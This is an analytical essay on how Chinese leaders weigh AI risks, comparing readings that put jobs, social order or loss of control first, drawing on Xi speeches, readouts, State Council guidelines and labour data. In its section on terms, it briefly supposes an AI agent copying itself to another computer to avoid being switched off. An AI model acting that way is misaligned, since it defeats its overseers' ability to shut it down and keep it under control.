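# Jobs, social stability and ethics in Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk

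## Who speaks for China's leadership and how their words reach the public

China's leaders describe artificial intelligence (AI) as an engine of economic growth that also brings risks, including lost jobs, social disorder, harm to ethics and, since 2026, machines that escape human control. Analysts disagree about which of these risks worries the leaders most, and whether any of them matters more to the leaders than growth. Nearly all the evidence comes from official texts. Some are from Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, and some are from officials several ranks below him. The public often sees only a summary of what a leader said. It therefore matters whose words a text contains and how complete it is.

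### The people at the top

The Chinese Communist Party directs the Chinese state, and power within the Party is concentrated at the top. Xi is the Party's general secretary, the country's president and chair of the commission that commands the army. Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* describes the general secretary's power under Xi as nearly supreme. He heads the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which holds the real power within the wider Politburo. The 24-member Politburo had lost three members to Xi's anti-corruption campaign by mid-2026, according to CTV News' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in anti-corruption campaign*. Below the Politburo is the Central Committee, whose roughly 200 full members usually meet once a year. The State Council is the government proper, and its head, the premier, ranks second in the system.

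These people make up the top leadership, and documents in the name of the Central Committee or the State Council also carry its authority. Ministers without a Politburo seat are not part of the leadership, and neither are China's AI scientists, though some of them have written about the dangers of advanced AI in far more detail than any politician. Gao Wen of Peking University, for example, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and he has lectured the Politburo on AI. Xi may well have heard Gao's views, but they are not Xi's own.

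### Which texts carry the most weight

In *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, the political scientist Holly Snape calls the report to the Party Congress "arguably the most important" of all Party documents, and the translators at CSIS, a Washington think tank, rate it similarly. Xi delivers the report every five years on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee, so it is both his speech and a collective statement by the Party.

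Between congresses, Xi's speeches set the party line. The Politburo, which generally meets monthly, then discusses policy proposals and checks progress on earlier ones. Formal documents of the Central Committee and the State Council come next in prestige, although officials who have to carry out a policy may care about them more than about any speech, because they contain the actual instructions. The type of document also matters. Under the official rules reproduced in CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, a "resolution" records major matters that a meeting has debated and passed, while a "decision" sets out rulings and arrangements on important business.

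The premier's government work report is the annual statement of what the government has done and plans to do, and the premier reads it to the national legislature each March. It ranks a little lower because it represents the government rather than the Party, but it is not the premier's statement alone, since the Politburo hears it before the legislature does. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) records that the Politburo heard the 2025 report on 28 February.

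Remarks by ministers and signed articles in the Party press come last, and they are mostly useful for showing how officials pass down a line set by the top leadership. For example, on 1 June 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, printed a speech by Xi on "future industries", meaning industries built on technologies that are only now leaving the laboratory. The same day, the science minister, Yin Hejun, explained the speech in a *Qiushi* article, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance*. Li Lecheng, who became minister of industry and information technology in 2025, did the same in the newspaper *People's Daily* with *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*. Eleven days later, the Party committee of Jishou University, a provincial university, met to study Xi's article using *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026), a reading pack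 for the committee's "first agenda item". Treating these texts as separate signs of concern would count Xi's speech several times.

Party leaders repeat themselves deliberately, announcing collective judgements in fixed phrases called *tifa* (提法), which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, describe as a code distinct from daily speech. A new or changed phrase can therefore be significant, while a minister's repetition of Xi's wording mostly shows that the minister is familiar with it.

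### How a study session works

Much of what outsiders know about Xi's views on technology comes from Politburo study sessions. At each session, an expert lectures the Politburo on one subject, and Xi then gives a speech. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, held the first on 26 December 2002. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) reports that a session usually lasts two hours, with about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and ten of closing remarks by the general secretary. Under Xi, the Politburo has held a session roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The 20th session, in April 2025, was on AI, which the Politburo had last studied in October 2018.

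Almost everything about a session is planned in advance. Politburo members can propose topics from their own policy areas, and Party offices and commissions can submit others, but Hart (2021) concludes in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* that Xi probably has the final say. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the content. Gore reports that one lecturer described spending four months and several mock seminars preparing a 45-minute talk, and ChinaTalk reports up to three dress rehearsals. The leader's view of the subject is usually settled before the expert speaks, and the session serves to broadcast it.

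The choice of topic is informative because officials across the country study what Xi said on matters in their field, and ministries cite it. When two Chinese agencies issued guidance on blockchain technology in June 2021, Hart notes, they referred to Xi's speech at an October 2019 study session. The mix of topics also changes with the leader. Hu's Politburo devoted 18 of its 77 sessions to economics and finance. Of the first 74 sessions under Xi, nine covered that subject and 17 covered the Party's own affairs. Technology has become a more frequent topic recently. It accounts for about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), compared with around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

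Gore thinks the sessions under Xi have drifted from real learning towards "policy signalling or political charade". Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, written in Hu's time, cautions that the publicised topics may only be those leaders want the public to think they care about. Both points limit what a session can reveal about leaders' private fears. They matter less when sessions are used as a guide to priorities, because a signal that tens of thousands of officials must study and act on is itself a kind of policy. Sessions have also occasionally had a visible effect. After a 2006 lecture on education led to what the lecturer remembered as a heated discussion of rural schools, the government raised subsidies for poor rural students.

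### Readouts and full texts

Within a day or so of a session, the state news agency Xinhua publishes a readout. This official summary names the topic and the lecturer and relays selected parts of Xi's speech, but leaves out the discussion. English versions can be even less detailed, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) observed of the coverage of that year's AI session. Sometimes *Qiushi* publishes a much fuller text, usually months later.

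The readout of a speech can differ greatly from the text published later, as it did for Xi's speech on future industries at a study session on 30 January 2026. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives the next day's readout in Chinese and English. In it, Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) but names none. In the text *Qiushi* published four months later, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) calls for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and lists three new kinds of risk to prepare for: technology slipping out of control, breaches of ethics and the abuse of data (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用).

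For four months, then, an outsider who relied on the readout could have wrongly reported that Xi held a session on frontier technology without mentioning loss of control. The longer text covers more than AI, however. The industries Xi named include nuclear fusion, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces as well as "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines that combine AI with a body), and a technology can slip out of control in any of these fields.

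Xinhua cut more than the risks from its readout. It also left out Xi's admission that China has many weak spots and a warning to local governments against wasting money on fashionable projects. Summaries of this sort tend to omit the awkward parts of a speech, whatever the subject.

The readout of Xi's speech on employment left out something similar. Xi gave the speech at a study session on 27 May 2024, and the readout, available as CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes That Promoting High-Quality and Full Employment*, blames employment problems on a mismatch between workers' skills and the jobs on offer. *Qiushi* printed a longer version that autumn, *促进高质量充分就业* (Xi, 2024), which adds deeper pressures: falling birth rates, ageing, uneven population change between regions, and the digital transformation of the economy, a phrase that comes close to AI without naming it.

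Even the longer texts need careful reading. The official English version of Xi's employment speech, *Advancing High-Quality and Full Employment* (2025), ends with a note that these are the "main points" of his remarks, so the text has been edited. The timing of publication is also a choice. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) describes how *Qiushi* printed the main part of that speech in August, six months after Xi gave it. The journal has held other speeches back for years. When it published a 2013 speech during the trade war with the United States, Zheng's *Xi Jinping speech from six years ago resurfaces* reported the judgement that the decision to publish had come "directly from Xi or his office". When a speech is published late, it therefore matters both when Xi gave it and when he wanted a wider audience to read it.

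When a readout mentions a risk, the leadership wanted the public to know that Xi had raised it. An omission shows only that the risk was not part of that day's message, and Xi may still have raised it at the meeting. The other Politburo members' remarks during their half hour of discussion almost never become public.

### Why jobs and unrest are political

The Party does not face competitive elections, and it bases its claim to govern partly on the promise that people's livelihoods will keep improving under its rule. A worker who loses a job to a machine has a reason to doubt that promise. In the 2024 speech, Xi called employment fundamental to people's wellbeing and tied it to "the long-term stability of the country". He made jobs for graduates and other young people the highest priority, and told officials to prevent a large-scale return to poverty through unemployment and to act as soon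 as they found a household in which nobody had work.

Unrest concerns the Party even more directly. At a study session on public security in February 2025, Xi put political security first, by which he meant the security of state power, the political system and its ideology. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary, AI security came up further down, in a list with disaster relief and food and drug safety. Worries about jobs and unrest are hard to separate. A leader may fear unemployment because it causes hardship or because people without work may protest, and could say the same thing about jobs for either reason.

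### Four terms

*Job displacement* is the loss of work to AI or another machine. A bank that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot has displaced them, even if the economy later creates jobs elsewhere.

The Party uses *social stability* to mean the absence of unrest and of organised challenges to its rule, and treats it as a condition of everything else. If a thousand taxi drivers block a city square to protest against driverless cars, officials will see a threat to stability even if the protest is peaceful.

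*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It can arise even when AI does exactly what its user asks. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to help design a virus that kills millions.

*Loss of control* (失控) means that a technology acts outside human command. An AI agent that copies itself to another computer to avoid being switched off would be a clear example. The damage might be trivial or catastrophic. What Chinese leaders mean by the word is disputed, since officials can also speak of losing control of a market or of public opinion.

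### Four ways to rank the leaders' worries

The record of what Xi and his colleagues have said supports at least four readings, and they are not equally easy to tell apart.

- Jobs come first. On this view the leaders see AI mainly as a threat to employment, above all for the young, and other dangers are secondary or distant.
- Social order comes first. Here the deepest concern is the Party's hold on society and public opinion, and unemployment matters chiefly because it can lead to unrest.
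- Loss of control has drawn level with both. Those who hold this view think that recent warnings about runaway technology reflect a real change of mind at the top, and that the leaders now take the danger as seriously as their older domestic worries.
- Growth outranks every risk. The leaders may sincerely hold all of these concerns and still put them aside whenever acting on them would slow the economy or China's technological rise.

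## The case that jobs are the leaders' main worry about AI

Xi listed employment among the problems raised by AI as early as 2018. In October 2026, the State Council's General Office sent every province and ministry 18 tasks on AI and jobs. The case that jobs come first for the leaders is supported by the texts in between, which become more specific almost every year, and by the rank that the Party gives to employment in general. Xi calls employment a "priority goal" of economic and social development, and the State Council has made avoiding mass unemployment its "bottom line" for the years to 2030. The obvious weakness of this case is that the most explicit statements about AI come from collective documents and ministers, and few come from Xi himself.

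### From one word in a letter to a national plan

In a congratulatory letter to the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, Xi wrote that AI was giving the economy new momentum and changing how people live and work. He said countries needed to cooperate more deeply to seize the opportunity and cope with "new issues in fields including law, security, employment, ethics and governance", in the English text of the bilingual report *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (新华网, 2018). According to USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), participants came from nearly 40 countries and regions, and more than 200 AI companies took part.

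Employment comes third of five in that list, and Xi did not elaborate on it. He, or whoever drafted the letter, had noticed the issue years before chatbots made it a common topic, but the letter does not show how much it worried him.

His speech to the Politburo's study session on employment in May 2024 is far longer, and supporters of the jobs-first reading rely heavily on it. Yet the text printed in *Qiushi* never uses the term "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). Apart from the reference to digital transformation, Xi came closest to the subject in an instruction to adapt education and training to a new technological revolution. Where he discussed new technology directly, he mostly treated it as a source of work, telling officials to create good jobs by upgrading old industries and planning for future ones.

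The speech matters more for what officials later did with it. Xi told them to assess how major policies and projects would affect employment, and to build an "employment-friendly development model" (就业友好型发展方式). That phrase is now in the title of the October 2026 guidelines on AI, and the assessments have become a procedure for checking AI projects. The Party uses fixed phrases carefully, so the repetition is good evidence that officials see AI's effect on jobs as part of a programme that Xi set out.

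Within four months, that programme explicitly included AI. In September 2024 the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on employment that included a call to "proactively respond to the impact" of AI and other emerging technologies on jobs (Zhou, 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). They also included plans for new work in the digital economy, green industries and the "silver economy" of goods and services for older people.

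The next step came in August 2025, when the State Council (2025) published its opinions on AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through almost every industry by 2035. The document's main purpose was to speed up the use of AI, but it also had clauses on jobs, which Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* summarises. The State Council wanted more training in AI skills, stronger assessment of the risks to employment, and innovation resources directed towards fields that create more jobs. It also told officials to calibrate the level of automation in manufacturing "scientifically", with stable employment in mind.

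That autumn, the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum called for a response to the effects of "new technologies" on employment, according to Geopolitechs' translation of a *Study Times* article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a state think tank. The matching sentence in the five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2026 instead refers to "artificial intelligence and other new technologies", as quoted by Zhong Ziyi (2026) in *系统构建适应人工智能发展的就业支持体系*. The plan also calls for strengthening AI's "job-creation effect".

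In the government work report delivered the same month, the premier promised more effective measures to promote employment and entrepreneurship as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). On 28 April the Politburo discussed the economy and called for a stronger employment-first policy, full implementation of AI Plus and better governance of AI. *China Politburo Signals Policy Support Focused on Jobs, AI, and Consumption*, by Zhu and Du, presents the employment and AI policies as separate items. Zhang Jun, chief economist at a brokerage, was the one who connected them, observing that efficiency gains from AI were changing companies' demand for staff. The April meeting is therefore good evidence that the Politburo cares about employment, but only weak evidence that it blames AI for employment problems.

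By June the connection was official policy. According to *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026), the State Council released its employment plan for 2026–2030 on 17 June. The plan made promoting jobs alongside AI a key task. Its opening section contains the "bottom line" on mass unemployment but still describes the main problem as a mismatch between workers and vacancies, as Xi did in 2024.

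### How officials reason about AI and jobs

Chinese officials start from the history of earlier technologies, and do not argue that the country should protect jobs by doing without AI. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment, and a commentary by Qiu Chaoyi (2026), *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, used the news to reassure readers. Qiu wrote that there was no need to treat AI as a monster, because steam engines, assembly lines and industrial robots had all replaced some workers but had also stimulated investment and demand and created a great many new jobs.

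AI is supposed to repeat the pattern by creating occupations and improving existing ones. Xinhua reports that China added 72 occupations, including "AI trainer", to its official classification over the past five years, and another 11 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Once the state recognises an occupation, local governments can certify people's skills in it and subsidise their training. *强化人工智能的就业创造效应* (Wang Yi, 2026), published in *People's Daily*, gives examples of how older jobs can improve. Factory robots can take over dangerous and exhausting work, and better route planning can save delivery riders wasted journeys. (Wang is a researcher, not the foreign minister whose name is spelled the same way in English.)

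Labour shortages are also part of the argument, because a machine displaces no one if it fills a post that nobody wants or that nobody is left to fill. Xi complained in 2024 that some jobs went unfilled while some people had no work, and he asked officials to find out why. About 300 million people will retire in the next decade, according to a Reuters report carried by Gulf Today.

Officials concede that other workers will lose out. In *完善人力资源供需匹配机制 促进高质量充分就业*, the human resources minister, Wang Xiaoping (2026), wrote in June that demand was falling for ordinary skills and rising for combined skills, and that workers' skills were going out of date faster. She also noted that AI was changing the distribution of income. She proposed retraining people and matching them to jobs better. In October, *如何促进高质量充分就业* (2026), an explainer on *Qiushi*'s website, stated the wider principle that development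 is the basic solution to unemployment but does not produce jobs automatically, so the government has to connect the two. The explainer refers readers to a longer article co-written by Mo Rong, the labour researcher who lectured the Politburo at the May 2024 session.

Officials conclude from these premises that China should keep adopting AI, but more slowly where many people would lose their jobs at once, and that it should retrain those affected and pay social insurance to those who cannot find work. Each of these measures gives more time for new jobs to appear, so the conclusion depends on enough of them appearing soon enough.

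Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists and a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns in a 2025 paper, *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. He argues that cutting labour is only one way to raise productivity, and that raising productivity is only one purpose of innovation, so law and policy should give developers reasons to build AI that does not aim to replace people. The paper opens with quotations from two Xi speeches that Cai connects himself, one from the April 2025 study session on AI and the other from the session on employment.

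The official diagnosis of a mismatch is also open to question. Training is the right remedy if vacancies exist and workers merely lack the skills for them, but if AI reduces the total amount of work, training mainly changes who gets the remaining jobs. Officials often cite a labour ministry estimate that China is short of more than five million AI specialists, with one candidate for every ten posts. But a dismissed telephone operator will not become an AI engineer after a few months of classes, and there are still few new jobs for people with modest qualifications. Zhong puts the number of data labellers, who tag images or text for AI systems to learn from, at only 58,000.

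Zhong and Gong both cite a popular World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million will appear, a net gain of 78 million. Gong's article makes clear that the gains reflect both technological progress and broader economic changes, so they are not an estimate of AI's effect on jobs, either worldwide or in China.

### The guidelines of October 2026

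The document promised in January came out on 23 October. The State Council's General Office had signed it a week earlier, with the State Council's agreement, and addressed it to provincial governments, ministries and other central bodies. The full Chinese text published by Yicai (2026) contains 18 tasks in six areas.

Four tasks concern creating jobs. Eastern regions are to develop the core AI industry, while central and western regions take on related work such as labelling data and making smart devices. Qualifying AI companies can get special loans meant for firms that keep or add staff. Small businesses are to get cheaper access to AI, start-ups can draw on state investment funds, and officials are to recognise new AI occupations more quickly.

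The second area, how companies adopt AI, contains the measures that matter most for the jobs-first reading. Officials are to encourage people and machines to work together in factories and on farms, and to expand employment in services. They should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they are to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use carefully and minimise the effect on workers (translation from Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). They must also set up a system to assess the risk AI projects pose to employment.

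This is the clearest sign that the leadership will accept slower adoption in some places to protect jobs. It is also consistent with Xi's 2024 speech, in which he promised support for industries that employ many people, and with the June plan, which gave priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*).

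Two tasks cover training. Universities and vocational schools are to add AI courses, including short "micro-majors", and local governments are to offer AI training to graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. Three more tasks cover employment services. Officials are to use AI to tell people which support they qualify for, use it to improve job-matching, and give displaced workers advice, training and help finding a job or starting a business.

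The fifth area covers workers' rights, social insurance and pay. Officials are to act against employers who use algorithms to discriminate, advertise fake jobs or intrude on workers' privacy and rest. They are to extend pilot schemes that insure people in new kinds of work, such as delivery riders, against injury. This area also includes a sentence about using the gains from AI to support employment and livelihoods, but no tax, fund or formula for sharing them.

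The last three tasks concern monitoring and emergencies. Departments are to share employment data, build early-warning models, and carry out a special survey of how far AI has spread and which jobs it has created or replaced. They must also add AI to the existing system for preventing and handling mass unemployment, and prepare response plans. Officials are to deal jointly with the risks AI creates for labour relations, which is the closest the guidelines come to expressing a fear of unrest.

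Some of these measures leave officials or companies free to do nothing. Others are firm instructions, but they bind officials more than employers.

| Measure | Who has to act | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment for AI projects that may hit employment hard, in fields subject to market-entry rules | Departments reviewing the project | Required at the review stage, with support for affected workers; no power to reject a project on these grounds |
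| Job-risk assessment in other fields | Governments and departments | Carried out "in light of actual conditions", so largely discretionary |
| Careful control of AI in labour-intensive industries | Governments and departments | An instruction, without named industries, limits or deadlines |
| Advance notice to workers and an "unemployment buffer period" | Companies | Encouraged only |
| Full and timely unemployment benefit | Social insurance authorities | Required under existing rules, for eligible workers who have paid in |
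| AI in the plans for dealing with mass unemployment | Governments and departments | Required |
| Pension cover for people in flexible work | Workers and local governments | Encouraged and supported |

The drafters left the buffer period largely up to companies. In June, Zhong had proposed a much stronger version in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Employers would keep employing workers whose jobs were at risk and guarantee them a basic living while they retrained, then give them priority for new posts. The company and public funds would share the cost. A company planning a major AI upgrade would also submit a report on the jobs affected, which officials would consider when awarding subsidies. The October text only encourages companies to "explore" a buffer period, tell workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

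The guidelines add no penalties for companies that ignore them, although existing labour law still applies. But they could change what companies do, because provincial officials control permits and subsidies and can informally pressure local employers. How much pressure officials apply will depend on whether their superiors judge them more on employment or on the spread of AI, and the guidelines include instructions to pursue both.

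### Dismissals blamed on AI

Arbitrators had already given some workers firmer protection. China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a "material change in objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In representative cases published in 2025, Beijing's labour arbitration authority held that a company's introduction of AI to replace certain posts does not count as such a change, Geopolitechs reports.

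The reasoning is presumably that adopting AI is the company's own decision, unlike a flood or a change in the law. Reuters, in the report carried by Gulf Today, says a Beijing court issued a landmark 2025 arbitration ruling that made it illegal to dismiss people solely to replace them with AI. Arbitration and court proceedings are different stages of a Chinese labour dispute. Arbitration normally comes first, and the losing side can often then go to court. Representative cases guide later decisions but don't bind every tribunal in the country.

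The ruling protects workers whose employer gives AI as the reason for dismissing them. A company can still negotiate a worker's departure, and it may be able to let a fixed-term contract run out. It can also stop hiring, so the ruling is least useful to new graduates, whose employment Xi has called the highest priority.

### The labour market behind the worry

A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate from Chinese universities and colleges in 2026. For comparison, China's cities and towns added 10.52 million jobs between January and September. Xinhua reported that this was 87.7% of the annual target, which implies a target of about 12 million. Not every graduate looks for work immediately, but many other people compete for the same jobs, including migrant workers and laid-off workers.

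China's surveyed urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% over the first eight months of 2026, the same as in 2025. In March it was 5.4%, just under the official target of 5.5%. But these figures cover workers of all ages, and they can stay steady while young people struggle to find work. Reuters described youth unemployment in March as persistently high. The government had just set a growth target of 4.5% to 5%, its lowest since the 1990s. In the same Reuters report, Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, predicted that automation would lower wages and raise youth unemployment further.

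It is much harder to say how much of this AI has caused. Researchers usually start by measuring *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle perform or assist with. An exposed job may disappear, but it may also become more productive and better paid. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect nearly 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, but these widely quoted figures cover both outcomes. Gong's list of highly exposed occupations in China runs from assembly-line workers and customer service staff to software engineers and junior accountants. The list matters politically because it includes the office jobs that graduates expect to get.

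Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, two economists at Peking University, reviewed the evidence on AI and inequality, including research on China, in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026). They found that the effect on inequality depends on whether companies adopt AI, which tasks it replaces or assists, what skills workers have, and how firms reorganise themselves. They want future research to measure actual adoption better and to look closely at how reorganisation affects young people and entry-level staff, both of which the leadership needs to understand.

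Zhang, Li and Ding (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Quality*, looked for effects across China using data from 30 provinces from 2011 to 2022. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each province with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between provinces, such as those between rich Shanghai and poor Gansu. They also tested for delayed effects and for the channels through which AI might affect employment quality. The design suits earlier waves of automation, but the data stop in the year ChatGPT appeared, and provincial averages cannot show which people lost or gained work.

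Job advertisements are more up to date. The consultancy PwC's *AI时代劳动力市场的双轨发展趋势* (2026) draws on more than a billion of them from six continents, including some from mainland China. It reports that in jobs making up 22% of postings, AI takes over the basic tasks and leaves people with more specialised work, while in jobs making up 52%, AI handles the complex tasks and lowers the expertise required. Employers are seven times as likely to seek abilities such as leadership and strategic thinking, which they used to expect only of senior staff, in the junior posts most exposed to AI as in those least exposed. That would make it harder for young people with no experience to find work. But these are worldwide figures, PwC sells advice on adopting AI, and advertisements don't show whom employers have dismissed.

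The same caution applies to the most striking Chinese figure, a 789% rise in new AI-related job postings recorded by the recruitment platform Maimai in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Xinhua gave no starting figure, so the number of postings may still be small.

Chinese leaders' worry about AI and jobs rests more on what might happen than on measured losses. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that just over 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI in some form by the end of 2025, so much of the effect on factory work may be still to come. Cai Fang told the 2026 Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, that the impact on employment remained highly uncertain and that China should prepare its institutions before it arrived. The leadership seems to agree that it lacks good information, since its October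 guidelines ordered a national survey.

### Do the leaders play down job losses?

Some observers see complacency in the same record, which might suggest that jobs are not the leaders' main worry. When the legislature met in March 2026, Reuters reported that policymakers and executives were playing down fears about employment and promoting AI as a way to create jobs. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Reuters that advancing AI appeared to be "a higher policy priority than pre-emptively addressing potential job displacement". Wang Xiaoping, the human resources minister, spoke that week of using AI to expand opportunities for graduates.

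One reply is that a government afraid of losing public confidence will not tell 12.7 million graduates that machines are about to take their jobs. This is plausible, but it doesn't carry much weight, because if both warnings and reassurances count as evidence of worry, nothing a leader says could count against the jobs-first reading.

Comparing what officials tell different audiences is more useful. Three months after her upbeat remarks in March, Wang Xiaoping wrote in *Study Times*, whose readers are mostly Party officials, that demand for ordinary skills was falling. Wang Yi made similar admissions to a wider audience in *People's Daily* in July, writing that AI would replace some low-skilled and repetitive jobs, might reduce workers' pay, and could put pressure on older and less educated people. Neither writer belongs to the top leadership, but Party newspapers would probably not print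 such statements if the leadership had forbidden the subject.

The timing of policy also weakens the charge of complacency. He's judgement was fair in March, when the five-year plan offered little more than general aims. Within seven months, the State Council's General Office had issued instructions on slowing adoption in vulnerable industries and preparing for mass unemployment. The details still partly support her view, because job-risk assessments cannot stop a project, companies can ignore the buffer period, and the first area in the guidelines is job creation.

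A more serious problem for the jobs-first reading is that employment would be a priority for the Party even without AI, because of the ageing population, the slower economy and the number of graduates. The record shows that leaders care a great deal about jobs and now name AI as one of several pressures on employment. It does not show that job loss worries them more than the other dangers they associate with AI, and Xi's main speeches on AI hardly mention jobs.

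The leaders may even see AI as part of the solution to China's employment problems. With 300 million people approaching retirement, they have reason to fear a shortage of workers in the 2030s as well as a lack of jobs now. On that view, the danger lies in the years before the shortage, because today's graduates cannot wait a decade for the labour market to tighten.

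## The case that social order and public opinion come first

Xi's main speeches on AI hardly mention jobs, but the first of them, in October 2018, did address social order. In it he asked officials to make deep use of AI in public security and to guard against its risks. If social order comes first, that pairing explains much of what the leadership has said about AI since. Xi and his colleagues would then judge the technology by its effect on the Party's hold over society, welcoming it where it helps officials watch, predict and persuade, and fearing it where it lets others persuade the public.

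The best evidence for this case is the rules that Chinese AI companies must follow. The leaders' speeches are weaker evidence, because in them the leaders describe AI as a help to propaganda at least as often as a danger to it.

### AI as an instrument of order

Xi first gathered the Politburo to study AI on 31 October 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*. Most of his speech, which DigiChina translated from the Chinese readout, concerned scientific rivalry and economic growth. Near the end, he called for AI in schools, hospitals and care for the elderly, and asked officials to combine it with "social governance", the Party's term for the everyday management of society, from public services to policing. He wanted government bodies to build AI systems for services and decision-making, pool their data and predict accurately what the public needs. He also wanted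 "the deep application of AI in the field of public security".

In the next sentence, Xi told officials to analyse and prevent the risks of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems.

The closeness of these sentences may mean little, since Xinhua may have put them together when it wrote the readout. The sentence on risk contains no reference to rumours, unrest or the Party, and "controllable" may have a political meaning here, but it has other meanings too. The passage shows that Xi wanted AI used in police work and official forecasting, and that he told the whole Politburo so.

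Security officials repeated the request. In September 2021 Chen Yixin, then secretary general of the Party commission that oversees law enforcement, toured seven cities in Guangdong province. The Star (2021) reported that uncertainty was rising at home and abroad and that Chen told officers to use big data and AI. He later became minister of state security and has written some of the most prominent warnings about AI as a threat in that post.

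### Two speeches in January 2019

On 21 January 2019 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders on "major risks" at the Central Party School. The premier, Li Keqiang, presided, and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee attended. According to Xinhua's readout, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, Xi covered risks in politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. On political security, he told officials to strengthen "mainstream public opinion", guide opinion more forcefully, speed up the governance of the internet and teach young people a correct outlook on the world.

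AI does not appear in that paragraph. Xi mentioned it in the one on science and technology, where he called for an early-warning system and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. Most of his other complaints there were about Chinese research, such as duplicated spending and scattered teams. Newsweek reported that Xi had warned of a threat from technology to "the party and society". That goes further than the readout, in which Xi did not connect AI with rebellion or public opinion.

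The same Newsweek article quotes Li Datong, a former journalist and a critic of Xi, who said of the speech: "There is no political security. There is only regime security." Official texts come close to supporting his claim. In May 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, with a section on putting political security first. Of the five headings in its chapter on the aims of security work, the first covers protecting the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, and the last covers making new fields of technology safe and reliable. Political security clearly ranks above the safety of technology, but it would do so even if AI did not exist. To show that the leaders worry about AI mainly as a political danger, one needs a text in which they connect AI to political security.

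Xi came closest on 25 January 2019, four days after the speech on major risks, when the Politburo toured the new-media operations of the *People's Daily* and held a study session on the media. The Chinese text of his speech at the session, which student Party branches at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reprinted, includes a story about a rumour. Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, who led a peasant revolt in 209 BC, had the words "Chen Sheng will be king" written on silk in red ink and hidden in a fish's belly. They also had someone imitate a fox crying out the same prophecy. Before long, Xi said, people believed it. He concluded that the ancients already knew how to use public opinion.

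In the same speech, Xi repeated an earlier warning that the Party would not pass the test of governing for the long term unless it passed the test of the internet. He said a single picture or video could spread explosively within a few hours and greatly affect opinion, which could benefit the country in the right hands but do unforeseeable harm in the wrong ones.

His references to AI itself were mostly hopeful. He asked the media to explore using it to gather, produce and distribute news, and to use mainstream values to "steer algorithms" (驾驭"算法"), meaning the software that decides which stories people see. He mentioned risk only in a brief instruction to guard against dangers from "big data and other new technologies".

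This speech is the best evidence from Xi himself for putting public opinion first, because it linked a planted message, its rapid spread and the survival of the government. But he gave it almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. He was worried about how messages spread and did not mention machines writing them.

### From a fake video to a crowd in the street

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, adds an earlier step to the danger Xi described, the fabrication of material to spread. Suppose a chemical plant explodes and local officials say nothing for six hours. Someone uses an AI tool to make a video of bodies being loaded into lorries, which once would have taken actors and a film crew. Hundreds of accounts post slightly different versions, and millions of people see one before the government announces the death toll. Many viewers don't believe the official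 figure, and some gather outside the city government.

In such a case, the Party fears losing what it calls "guidance of public opinion," its ability to decide which account of an event people hear first and how they interpret it. The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, says this guidance has been a cornerstone of media control since June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square.

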